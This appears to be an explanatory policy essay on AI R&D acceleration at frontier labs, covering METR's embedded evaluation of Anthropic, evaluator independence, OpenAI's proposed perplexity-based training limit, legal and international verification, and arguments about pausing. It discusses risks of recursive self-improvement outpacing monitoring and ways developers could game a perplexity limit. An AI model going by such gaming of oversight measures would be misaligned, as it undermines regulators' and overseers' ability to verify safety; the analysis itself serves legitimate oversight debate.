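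On 5 November METR published a much larger study. Between 12 August and 29 October its researchers examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

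METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established this from the public version alone.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the study's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Anthropic agreed five days after the study came out. It may have been about to do so anyway, but the study would have made it awkward to deny.

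Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is an information hazard, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Because METR could disclose the redactions, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. McCandlish added that this project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from them, so it doesn't show how well the October terms will work.

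Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that talk of auditing was premature. An auditor needs precise claims and settled methods, but companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Developers could then copy each other's safeguards, and scientists who gain nothing from faster progress could help set standards. Open evidence would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November study only partly met this standard.

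### Who evaluates, who chooses and who pays

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He says those banks get whole teams of examiners, who can draw on decades of experience. The security industry would benefit from more auditing, but the workload is a real problem.

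Suppose three internal records reveal a broken rule, and the team has time to read only a random tenth of all the records. It would miss all three about 73% of the time. A tip from an employee could lead the team directly to them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

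Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. This lets them avoid the harshest ones, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). This is much better than a fee, but METR can't do the work without the access. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

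An experiment with pollution auditors suggests a remedy. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution. AI companies could likewise pay into a fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators. But few organisations can assess a frontier developer, so the body would have a short list to choose from.

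### A limit on perplexity

Evaluators at Anthropic can't restrain other developers. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an industry-wide limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The limit would use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

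To calculate it, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is e^*L*. For example, if a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, *L* is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The last two rows below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

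| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
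| The next range | 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Even small differences like these add up over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 would give the actual wording about ten billion times as much probability as a model at 0.99.

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki expects more to appear in the next range, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, before monitoring has caught up. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*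 notes that he has not set a first limit or a date.

A limit of this kind would have a practical advantage over most capability thresholds. Developers can follow the score during training and stop before the model reaches the limit, whereas they may discover a dangerous ability only after somebody thinks to test for it.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. The first is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief has also raised. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their scores, measured as loss per token, will be 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but a company that trained on more code would still look better on a test made of code. A developer close to the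 limit could also leave out some relevant training data to get a worse score, then add the data later.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step, for example, makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of the progress in between. This is the most serious objection to using perplexity alone, and it means the "other measurements" would matter at least as much.

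No model can predict text perfectly, and researchers don't know how low the score can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 38% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. Equal falls in the score may therefore reflect very different gains in ability. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

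### What the disclosure cost OpenAI

Leading developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki accepted that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors also learned that further progress in pre-training had brought breakthroughs in mathematics, which may persuade some of them to invest more in pre-training. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. OpenAI did not explain how it achieved the scores, so a rival that wants to match them still has to find its own method.

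Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for making the disclosure despite a real disadvantage to itself. The size of that disadvantage is hard to judge, and OpenAI may also benefit, since the figures are advertising for its progress and a common standard might be based on the measure it already uses. Still, the disclosure gave outsiders information they could not have got elsewhere. Cotra hoped other companies would do the same.

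Nathan Calvin of Encode suspects that the unredacted METR study contains equivalent scores for Anthropic, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic could probably publish them without revealing the roadmap that worries McCandlish, because a score shows how fast a company is progressing but not its methods. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative.

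### From voluntary steps to law

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A signatory could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its pledge. An open letter from employees of AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", also calls for a slower pace.

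In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. The table matches each principle with the closest step.

| Principle | Closest voluntary step by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Outside reviews of parts of those reports |
| Embedded evaluators | The METR team |
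| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Delayed pre-training of its next model and a pause in general releases |

Anthropic can abandon any of these steps, and its rivals don't have to take them. A federal law could solve both problems, but the two main proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, had not become law. Zvi thought Anthropic's draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The state and European laws in force do not limit how fast a developer may advance.

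Developers could instead agree on a limit among themselves, but competition law makes this risky. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among the largest AI companies to hold back better products could look like one. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might be more lenient towards a limit on dangerous training, but few companies would want to risk being the first sued over one.

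Each company can lawfully slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask Congress for a limit. Congress could also exempt a particular safety agreement from competition law. Cotra observes that legal and social obstacles already make it very hard for rivals to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish. Publishing OpenAI's scores, as Pachocki decided to do, avoided some of that difficulty, but a binding agreement to stay above a certain perplexity would not.

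### Checking a limit between countries

An American law would not bind Chinese developers working in China. In September the American and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help them respond to an accident, but neither government could use it to check whether the other is keeping to a limit.

Arms control offers a precedent for closer checks. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah, to monitor what left the gates. Similar checks would be harder for AI because a model's weights, unlike a missile, can be sent over a network.

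Each country would need to know where the other's large collections of AI chips are, what those chips have been doing, and how capable the resulting models are. Finding large data centres is the easiest of these tasks, because satellites can see them and they use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could check what the chips had been doing by collecting sealed records of a training run and repeating randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. They could check a perplexity limit by testing the model on a secret text inside the owner's building and taking away only the score. They would also have to make sure the owner had shown them its best model.

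A limit on the number of chips would be simpler to check, but it might miss much of the progress. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. If better methods each year doubled what developers could get from the same chips, then after three years a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the models as well as the chips, and both governments would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

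Inspectors need to catch serious violations, though not every violation, while the other country can still respond. Faster AI research leaves them less time. Annual inspections might be enough for missiles but too infrequent for a model that someone can train in three months.

### The case against slowing down

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he expects AI to bring benefits in medicine and other fields.

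If advanced AI would save five million people a year once it existed, delaying those benefits by a year would mean five million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. That reduction will seem easy to achieve to anyone who puts the risk above 10%, but not to someone who thinks it is close to zero. A delay that nobody used for safety work might not reduce the risk at all.

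A limit also helps developers who ignore it. If the leading companies stopped for six months and developers four months behind them kept up their pace, those developers would end up two months ahead. They might slow down without a leader to copy, but relying on this would be a considerable risk for the leaders. This is a good argument for including as many developers as possible, and for releasing everyone from the agreement if a major one refuses to join.

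Slowing down could make later progress more abrupt. During a pause, companies would keep buying chips and thinking of better methods, and could use them all at once when the pause ended. A series of small limits, each with its own safety milestone, would reduce this danger more than one long halt.

Others object that better models are needed to make AI safe. Such models find software flaws before attackers do and can help researchers study how other models behave. Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts this work will speed up enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training. Developers could test his view by limiting the training of more capable models while giving safety researchers unlimited use of existing ones.
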